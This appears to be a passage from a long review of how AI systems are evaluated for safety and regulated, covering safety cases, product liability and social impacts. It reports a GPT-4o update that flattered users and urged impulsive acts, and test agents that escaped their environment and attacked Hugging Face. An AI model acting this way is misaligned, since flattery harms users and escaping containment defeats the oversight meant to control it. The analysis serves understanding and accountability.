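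*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" for its training runs. It said making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power was difficult because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". Unlike an engineer, who knows what each pump in a cooling system is for before assembling it, a lab finds out much of what a model can do only after training it, and evidence about the last model may not apply to the next.

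This explanation is convincing for a general-purpose model that millions of people will use in unpredictable ways, but less so for a model with one narrow use. A plant operator could let a model suggest valve settings, have simple conventional software reject any setting outside a safe range, and base most of the safety case on that software. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment during training, but not this kind of use. OpenAI has therefore borrowed a tool from reliability engineering mainly to treat AI as an agent.

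Chen (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that OpenAI's former safety lead wants "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning in frontier model releases. Redundancy helps only to the extent that the layers fail for different reasons. If a lab uses one model to filter requests, a closely related model to monitor the answers and a third to investigate alerts, the beta factor (the share of failures that have a common cause) could be high enough to cancel much of the benefit.

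### Safety standards in an arms race

A safety case also requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies have taken it upon themselves to make this decision and have used a supposed arms race with China to justify weaker standards.

Their main comparison is with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose a person to an annual risk of death no higher than one in 10,000, with a design target of one in 100 million. In a country of 300 million people, the limit would allow 30,000 deaths a year and the target would allow three. Starr thought experts should calculate such risks and a democratic society should then decide which ones to accept. The United States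 kept to this approach during a real nuclear arms race, so Khlaaf and West consider competition with China a poor excuse for abandoning it.

They call the current trend "safety revisionism". They argue that AI companies have taken over terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but loosened their meanings, so a system can appear to meet an established standard that nobody has applied to it. Armed forces and infrastructure operators then adopt unreliable systems in the name of national security, which gives adversaries new weaknesses to exploit.

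The last step is the strongest part of the argument, because it should persuade even someone who cares only about winning the race. An army with an unreliable targeting system is weaker than one without it. The claim that urgency has lowered standards is harder to assess. In June 2026 the US government used national security powers to force two Anthropic models off the market over a jailbreak, so national security pressure can evidently make some tests stricter. So far it has done this for misuse rather than for reliability.

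Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as a standard for AI in defence, because AI fails differently from people and less predictably. Their position is sensible for weapons, since a military can usually choose not to use a bad one, but it is harder to accept for a clinic, where patients may not be seen at all without the AI.

### Tests designed for other conditions

A model that is safe enough in one hospital can be dangerous in another. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) argues that most safety tests assume the stable electricity, plentiful staff and good data of rich countries. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization considers 4.45 necessary for universal health coverage.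 Around 1% of the world's health data comes from African countries.

AI is being introduced in these conditions anyway. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary healthcare clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. The programme is a response to staff shortages, which also leave fewer people to catch the model's mistakes.

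Ireri and colleagues break a risk into a hazard (the source of danger), a vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do damage) and an exposure (the extent of contact between the two). The same hazard, such as a wrong diagnosis, does more harm where no second doctor can question it, and an error in one service can spread to others that depend on it. The fault tests described earlier would capture little of this, because an agent can pass them by retrying a failed request, which doesn't help during a six-hour power cut.

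Ireri and colleagues would also lower the economic threshold for severe harm to 5% of a country's GDP. A loss of $200 billion, within the range that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts as severe, is about 6% of Britain's GDP but roughly 150% of Kenya's. The 5% threshold would be about $6.5 billion for Kenya and about $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, whose whole economy is smaller than California's $1 billion threshold. A proportional threshold seems clearly better for deciding whether a country could recover.

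The case rests mainly on facts about clinics and power grids rather than on tests of models used in them, so it shows that current results may not transfer to those settings but doesn't establish how badly they fail to transfer. Ireri and colleagues also define severe risks narrowly, as sudden harm that would not have happened without the AI. A diagnostic tool that caused 1,000 deaths over ten years would fall outside their definition, even though slowly accumulating errors are one of the likelier ways for an unreliable clinical tool to kill people.

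### What reliability tests leave out

Rabanser and colleagues measure natural variation and accidental faults, and they exclude deliberate attacks. A system can therefore have a very good reliability record and very poor security, because attackers look for the inputs that cause failures instead of meeting them at random. If a plant monitor misreads one input in ten million, its operators may never see the error in normal use. An attacker who finds that input can send it every day, and AI makes such inputs easier to find.

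A reliability record also covers only a system's past work. Organisations build one up over months of routine tasks, then give the system more responsibility. If the next version is suddenly much more capable, the record describes a different system, and people will soon give the new version tasks that the old one never attempted. The new version's mistakes may do more damage even if they are no more frequent, because an agent that can administer a company's servers can destroy more than one that only drafts emails.

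Finally, a system can be reliably wrong. An agent that fails every task in every run has p = 0 throughout, so its outcome consistency is (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1, a perfect score. A more realistic example is a benefits system that misreads one rule and rejects every widowed applicant, in every run and however they word the application. It would score well on consistency and robustness. Checking its accuracy for widowed applicants separately would expose the error, unless the answer key contains the same misreading.

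## Treating AI as an ordinary product and testing for harm to users

If that benefits system wrongly rejects a widowed applicant, the applicant can complain, and if enough applicants do, somebody will look for the fault. Product safety depends on this kind of feedback. A manufacturer tests for the harms it can foresee, sells the product with warnings, collects complaints, recalls the product if the complaints show a pattern, and compensates the people it has injured. The threat model is an ordinary customer who gets hurt while using the product in a way the manufacturer should have expected.

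### From defects to tests

American courts mostly deal with three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect affects a single unit, such as one car with a badly fitted brake. A design defect affects every unit. A warning defect means the maker didn't tell people about a risk they couldn't easily see. A chatbot's users largely share the same few models, so lawsuits over chatbots mostly concern design and warnings. In many states, someone who alleges a design defect has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. For a chatbot, the alternative might be last month's version, so a test that compares two versions could be important evidence in court.

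In negligence cases, courts judge the company's conduct rather than its product. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula, under which a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a test of how a chatbot responds to suicidal users costs $2 million a year, and skipping it adds a 25% chance of harm that a court would value at $12 million. The expected loss is $3 million, so the company should run the test. Courts rarely have numbers this precise, but the formula explains why lawyers argue so much about whether a harm was foreseeable, since the probability of a harm nobody could have expected would have looked close to zero at the time.

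Foreseeable use includes predictable misuse, such as teenagers lying about their age or people asking chatbots for medical advice regardless of the terms of use. Each of the main product tests starts from a situation like these.

| Problem | What testers do | What a good score can hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disallowed content | Request forbidden material and count the answers that supply it | Harm in conversations where nobody requests anything forbidden |
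| Sycophancy | Have users take opposite sides of a question and check whether the model agrees with both | Flattery that builds up over weeks |
| Emotional dependence | Grade replies to users who are withdrawing from other people | Whether those users go on withdrawing |
| Users in crisis | Grade replies to signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Crises that users mention only indirectly |
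| Protection of minors | Repeat the tests with a user whom the system knows to be under 18 | Teenagers whom the system takes for adults |
| Privacy | Request private people's details, or try to extract them from the model's training data | Misuse of the conversations that the company stores |
| Bias | Change only a name, sex or ethnicity in a request and compare the answers | Unfairness to groups that the testers left out |

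### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update flattered users excessively and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

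OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

- **Offline evaluations**, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The results generally looked good.
- **Safety evaluations** that could block a release. These dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health.
- **Trials with a small number of users**, known as A/B tests. These people seemed to like the new version.
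- **Hands-on sessions with expert testers**, which staff call "vibe checks". Some testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

OpenAI discounted the warning in the last result. Its managers had to choose between a few people's impressions and favourable numbers, and they chose the numbers. OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision.

No release test covered sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time and its Model Spec explicitly discouraged the behaviour. The company was also researching related problems, including emotional reliance, but hadn't made that work part of its release process. Long-range autonomy was in much the same position before the Hugging Face break-in. The threat model helps explain why release tests missed sycophancy, since most of the tests that could block a release assumed the danger came from the user, whereas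 a sycophantic model harms the user.

The user trials were misleading. OpenAI had added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The trials also measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so they favored a model that had learned to please people. Customer complaints help reveal most defects, but people tend to enjoy flattery, at least at first.

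OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only a proxy measurement or testers' impressions. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users volunteer to try new versions early. These changes are sensible, and the promise about impressions matters most because it addresses the mistake directly. But OpenAI didn't say how much concern from testers would be enough to block a launch, so in a similar case managers would still have to make a judgement under pressure to release.

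The episode also shows how much easier it is to recall a chatbot than a car, since OpenAI replaced the faulty product everywhere in about a day. But a recall can also distress users. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu in August 2025, users who had become attached to it protested, and the company soon restored it for paying customers.

### Measuring distress and dependence

In the same month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. OpenAI published a post that day about how its safeguards can fall short, including in long conversations. Two months later it expanded its standard tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm, to include emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies. The timing suggests that the lawsuit sped up this expansion, although OpenAI had begun researching emotional reliance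 before the suit.

The table's figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The automated scores compare the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with the October version. Each score is the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's written guide in a test of more than 1,000 hard conversations. The last column is based on clinicians' ratings of the October model and the older GPT-4o.

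| Area | Signs that OpenAI looks for | Users per week | Messages | Automated score | Fewer bad replies than GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis and mania | Possible signs of a mental health emergency | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | Users: explicit signs of planning or intent. Messages: implicit signs of suicidal thoughts also count | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
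| Emotional reliance | Possible exclusive attachment to the model, at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from the spring of 2025, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Even 0.15% of that audience would be 750,000 people. But the rates describe the state users are in, not harm the model caused. Many of these people would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and some probably got useful help from it.

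Small measurement errors can also change these rates substantially, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million messages (0.01%) show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 900 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. That makes about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. OpenAI can subtract the false alarms it expects, but if the false-alarm rate is actually 0.11% instead of 0.10%, about 1,000 more will be left in its estimate, which will more than double. OpenAI warns that it may revise its figures substantially and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

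Test scores avoid this problem because testers choose the conversations. OpenAI built its new test sets around cases that its existing models were getting wrong, so a score of 92% doesn't mean that 8% of real conversations in this area go badly. OpenAI also uses the same written guides to teach the model and to grade it, so a model can learn what the guides reward without becoming equally good at whatever they leave out.

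The clinicians' results suggest that this may have happened. On the automated psychosis and mania test, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of about 89%. Clinicians found a reduction of only 39%, even though they were comparing the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already rated worse in mental health emergencies than the August GPT-5. The two tests used different conversations, so this isn't proof, but the clinicians' figure is probably safer to rely on.

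Clinicians also disagree with one another, with pairs reaching the same verdict on 71% to 77% of replies. If half the replies were bad, random guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the clinicians were roughly halfway between chance and full agreement. A rise from 92% to 95% on this scale would be hard to interpret when the experts differ this much.

Long conversations are harder to test than single replies. If a model gave a safe reply 99.9% of the time, and its errors were independent, someone who received 1,000 replies would have a 63% chance of getting at least one unsafe one (1 − 0.999^1000). The real risk could be higher for some users, because a model that has accepted a delusion in one reply is more likely to build on it in the next. In October 2025, OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability on a set of difficult long conversations. It has since described tests that simulate extended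 conversations about mental health, and a way to carry safety information forward so that ChatGPT can recognise risks that become clear only over time.

GPT-6 Astra's higher scores on the under-18 tests in September 2026 suggest further improvement. These scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't replace the 2025 estimates of how many users are in trouble.

All of these tests grade what the model writes. To find out whether people become more dependent, researchers have to follow users over time. A team from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 volunteers for four weeks in early 2025 and found that heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. The volunteers chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use. A study like this also takes far longer than the few days a company may spend checking an update.

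### How outsiders get tests onto the list

Many other cases followed Raine. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes seven that two legal groups filed in November 2025 on behalf of teenagers and adults. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Their claims include wrongful death, product liability and negligence. A Californian court has since combined several of the mental health cases into one proceeding, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that the families are now testing in San Francisco whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. In October 2026, the legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new negligence suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

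State governments began suing OpenAI in June 2026. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* counts ten claims in Florida's complaint, including two for product liability and two for negligence. Eight more states sued on 14 October. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions and gives dangerous medical advice. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states share the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. The number of suits therefore reflects political pressure more than the strength of the evidence.

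That pressure is considerable, because Meta had just agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI responded to the states by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and "industry-leading age-specific protections" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The company had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August.

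Some plaintiffs argue that AI companies owe a duty of care to people other than their users. British Columbia is suing OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. To avoid such a claim, a company would have to test how well it detects threats to other people and how often it would report someone harmless.

Legislatures have focused on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. Since November 2025, New York has required their operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are talking to a machine. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules and adds break reminders for users the operator knows are minors. It also lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, it will require operators to report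 each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number will be hard to interpret because it rises both when more users are in distress and when a company gets better at noticing them. The procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts is not a test, but an operator is unlikely to know whether it works without testing it.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can demand companies' tests. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they measure and monitor the harm that companion chatbots do to children. In a broader inquiry in 2026, it sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported in October that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that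 Anthropic had warned of significant costs and possible changes to how it designs its models.

The commission is relying on its power over unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. It is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something important to them. Neither definition mentions AI or sets a minimum number of deaths, so the commission can act on harms far below the thresholds in the frontier laws. It can also question a company's claims about its own testing, so a company that advertises strong protections for teenagers should have results to support them.

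Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, as well as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban came after users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children at the start of the year. A ban makes testing fairly simple, because nobody has to estimate how much harm each image would do. The developer of an image generator can try many ways of getting it to make a fake nude from a photograph of a consenting adult and count how often they work.

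Legal pressure can also discourage testing. The plaintiffs who sued OpenAI in November 2025 are using its internal warnings against it, and a cautious lawyer might conclude that a company is safer without such warnings on file. Ignorance is a weaker defence when the law covers what a company should have known or a regulator can demand to see its tests. Even so, managers will probably be more eager to run tests they expect to pass.

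### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in, in the clearest attempt so far to treat a failure of autonomous agents as an ordinary business failure. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, compared the company's duties to those of a firm that makes "a car or a toy" (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

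The complaint's argument is about ordinary care, but its caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than negligence or product liability. This choice makes sense because Hugging Face hadn't bought the models that attacked it, and most of the agents were copies of a model that wasn't on sale. A state can bring a nuisance claim over any activity that endangers the public, whether or not there is a customer. It can also challenge misleading statements under the unfair competition law. California says that OpenAI promised secure test environments and robust monitoring, and then broke its internal policies.

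The case for foreseeability looks strong because OpenAI's staff had seen warnings in May and June. Nobody predicted the attack on Hugging Face itself, but courts generally require a defendant to have foreseen the kind of harm, not every detail of how it came about.

OpenAI's spokesman said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That would be a weak defence in a negligence case. In 1932 Learned Hand ruled against the owners of two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. OpenAI's reply is stronger as a complaint about fairness, and it would be useful to know how other labs' test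 environments compare.

California also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to judge because the July evaluation alone involved tens of thousands of agents, and the incidents may range from trivial to serious. The alleged targets of other attacks include foreign government databases that hold health information. More detail would show how serious the incidents were, but California accuses OpenAI of withholding it. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) quotes the state as saying it received "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem. A court can order a company to hand over documents, which the outside investigators from METR and Redwood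 Research could not do.

A public-interest law group sued over the attack before California did, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

Treating the break-in as a failure of care changes what a company ought to test. A company worried about misaligned agents would measure how readily a model attacks outsiders, while one worried about negligence would examine the test environment, the alarms and the people on duty, much as a firm that tests explosives inspects the bunker. Those checks were badly needed in July, and they don't depend on any theory of why the agents attacked. This approach is limited because the standard of "ordinary" care comes from experience, and nobody has much experience of containing a thousand cooperating agents.

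California's complaint doesn't treat AI entirely as an ordinary product. It also includes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". In October, some of the eight states went further and asked courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Both cases suggest that consumer lawyers will use ordinary law to address such risks when they have no better tool.

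### Learning from harm

The main advantage of the product framing is the amount of evidence it can draw on. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million weekly users and seriously harms one in a million of them. A test of 30,000 typical conversations would have about a 3% chance of including even one such case. In actual use, 500 people would be harmed each week, and some of them or their families would complain. Complaints can also reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to an extent it hadn't seen a year earlier, a use that no list of threat models written in 2023 would have given much weight.

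But this evidence comes from people who have already been hurt, and courts respond to it slowly. The GPT-4o update lasted less than a week, while families who sued in 2025 were still in the early stages of their cases in November 2026. By the time a court decides whether a model was defective, the company will probably have replaced it several times.

Liability is also a poor deterrent against very large harms. Imagine a company worth $1 trillion takes a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can't pay more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and a $2 billion precaution would look like a waste of money to its shareholders. Severe enough damage might also leave no working court to award compensation.

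The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a company causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk it took. The Hugging Face attack is close to the case Weil had in mind. The remedy would work only if catastrophes usually follow smaller accidents of the same type. Judges would also have to estimate how bad an event that never happened might have been.

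### Critics of "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that AI is a normal technology is much broader than product law, but it relies on a similar belief that society can notice problems and correct them in time. The fullest criticism comes from the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI rapidly taking over AI research. The group's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that people already use chatbots for serious work without waiting for cautious institutions to approve, that AI could greatly speed up its own development, and that outside controls may not contain a system more capable than the people running them. It also objects to setting catastrophic risks aside as speculative, since nobody has shown that they are small.

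On the question of speed, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having access to a tool is different from depending on it. They point out in their 2025 guide that almost a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using one on a given day. This answer is convincing for hospitals and factories, which have to reorganise before they benefit from AI. It is less convincing for personal use, because a lonely teenager doesn't have to reorganise anything before confiding in a chatbot. Slow adoption also doesn't delay updates to products people already use, and the sycophantic GPT-4o reached its users in about a day.

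On control, they reply that engineers have many methods that don't depend on a model's good intentions, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and strict limits on access. July's events partly support both sides. The agents got through the barriers around them, as the critics would expect, but OpenAI had not taken basic precautions, and Hugging Face eventually shut the agents out.

They argue that estimates of the chance of catastrophe have no reliable basis, because there are no past cases to count. They prefer policies that help whether or not the danger is real, such as better defences and incident reporting. This is a reasonable way to choose among cheap policies. It is less helpful for expensive precautions that make sense only if the danger is real, such as pausing a large training run, because somebody then has to judge how likely the danger is.

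The two camps have more in common than it may seem from their slogans. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published in the magazine *Asterisk*, members of both agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems shouldn't control critical systems. They also agreed that an AI able to do nearly everything people can do, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology. They still disagree about how soon that could happen, and they are unlikely to find out from complaints about current products.

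## Effects on society that testing one model cannot show

Some harms appear only when many organisations use AI. These include the loss of junior jobs, the concentration of power in a few companies or governments, the weakening of public debate, and discrimination that people can't escape by applying elsewhere. Such harms can be hard to report. Someone harmed by a product usually knows what to complain about, but a graduate who can't find work because employers now give junior tasks to AI may never learn which jobs those employers decided not to advertise.

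### Why a test on one model misses them

AI's effect on employment depends on how much customers buy as well as on what a model can do. Suppose AI lets each programmer produce twice as much software. If customers then buy 50% more software, employers need 25% fewer programmers (1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75). If software becomes so cheap that customers buy 150% more, employers need 25% more programmers. A test of the model's coding ability would give the same score in both cases.

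Similar models can also take over more or less of somebody's work depending on the product built around them. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared its chat and office products with Claude Code, its tool for programmers. People writing a blog post or article typically went through 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and office products, but typed a single prompt in Claude Code. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decided for itself, Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average, and 0.26 points higher when only Sonnet models were compared.

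Discrimination gets worse when many organisations rely on the same model. If ten employers each wrongly reject one in five qualified applicants and their mistakes are independent, all ten will reject about one qualified applicant in 10 million (0.2^10). If they all use the same model and it makes the same mistakes every time, all ten will reject one in five. The error rate in a bias test run before release would be 20% in both cases.

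These effects also build up over years, during which a lab may replace its model many times, so no single release stands out as the cause. It is also hard to say who is responsible when a lab sells a tool, an employer stops hiring trainees, and customers enjoy lower prices. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay by contrasting cars with social media. After a crash, investigators can usually trace the harm to a product failure, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds have done.

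### Decisive and accumulative risk

Slow harms might also add up to a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions together have a large effect.

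The paper illustrates accumulative risk with an imagined scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and mass surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

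In this scenario, the labs' existing hacking tests are relevant to the trigger, but none of their tests measures how fragile society had already become. This gap matters because the same blackout would do much less damage to a country whose citizens still believed official announcements.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that nobody can track so many interacting causes by arguing that the complexity is real and is a reason to monitor them. The paper proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI and a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. This seems sensible, but Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. Without them, a monitoring body could find that trust had fallen and unemployment had risen but not know whether to raise an alarm.

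Narayanan and Kapoor rank social harms above catastrophe if AI is a normal technology, because such harms arise when people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests, which amplifies weaknesses that society already has. They point to the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions and inequality without any loss of control over machines. They say this change of focus roughly matches Kasirzadeh's distinction, with two differences. Kasirzadeh's account still relies heavily on attackers, whereas they are worried about "the current path of capitalism". They also think these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

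Their version is easier to investigate because it doesn't depend on a final collapse. Mass unemployment would be bad even if civilisation survived it comfortably. But their ranking assumes that civilisation does survive. Someone who expects AI to escape human control could accept everything they say about inequality and still rank catastrophe first.

The two sets of risks can also call for opposite policies, since restricting a powerful model to prevent misuse concentrates power. Labs have begun to consider the more sudden ways power could become concentrated. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields where fast progress could rapidly disrupt the global balance of power. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry at that threshold include controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from misusing its models. The threshold doesn't cover slower changes, such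 as a company becoming dominant over ten years by selling a better product.

### Who evaluates social impacts

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of what developers test in this area. It draws on 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, 248 later sources (mostly academic papers and public leaderboards by outsiders), and interviews with ten people from organisations that develop models.

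Coders scored every report from 0 to 3 on each of seven types of impact. A report scored 0 if it contained no evaluation, 1 if it mentioned the subject vaguely, 2 if it gave a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the result. For environmental and financial costs, the coders looked for information on hardware and resources instead of test scores. Two people independently coded a subset of 390 items as a check.

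The table shows how detailed the developers' release reports were in 2022 (17 models) and in the first three quarters of 2025 (47 models). The averages are calculated from the quarterly scores that Reuel and colleagues published.

| Type of impact | 2022 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 0.9 | 0.7 |
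| Environmental costs | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Financial costs | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Part of the decline could come from new companies that publish very little, such as xAI, whose models in the sample scored zero on everything. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models and only vaguely for its most recent one. Environmental reporting is the clearest case, because developers had already shown that they could do it. One interviewee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies didn't want to look bad. Reporting on bias rose sharply in the third quarter of 2025, but that quarter included only 11 models, too few to establish a recovery.

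Outsiders' evaluations scored 2.64 on average, compared with 0.77 for developers' reports, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. The researchers found the outside sources by searching for evaluations of social impact, so nearly all of them contained one, whereas developers' reports counted even if they never mentioned the subject. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not how good its tests are.

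A later version appeared in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Its searches end in October 2025, so the findings don't cover models released since then.

Reuel and colleagues deliberately left job loss, inequality and the concentration of authority out of the seven types because these effects depend on how people use a model. "Labour" in this study means the people who label data and moderate content, not workers whom AI might replace. A developer could therefore get full marks in every category without examining any of the effects that Narayanan and Kapoor consider most important.

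### What researchers measure instead

Researchers who study these effects have to look at people and organisations as well as models. They mostly use four methods, and each has a different weakness.

| Method | How it works | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usage data | A lab samples its customers' conversations and sorts them by task | Rival models, and people who don't use AI |
| Field experiments | An employer gives an AI tool to randomly chosen staff | Jobs lost at competing firms, and effects that take years |
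| Labour statistics | Researchers compare employment and pay across occupations | Why they changed |
| Population surveys | Researchers question a random sample of the public | Effects that people don't notice |

Anthropic's Economic Index is the best-known example of the first method. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) got its measures by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts, such as how complex a task was and whether Claude succeeded. The Index also separates automation, where Claude does a task with little input from the user, from augmentation, where the two work on it together.

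The June edition added a survey of about 9,700 users, whose answers Anthropic linked to samples of their conversations. Over a third thought a junior colleague had more than a 60% chance of losing their job within a year. The survey is a useful sign of what heavy users expect, but the respondents don't represent the general population. About 30% worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

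In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern at Anthropic itself. By August, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and junior posts made up a smaller share of its technical hiring. Anthropic is an unusual company, so these changes may be an early sign of what other employers will do, or they may be specific to one AI lab.

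### A payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examines whether hiring is falling more widely, using records from ADP, a large American payroll company. The sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. The paper divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect.

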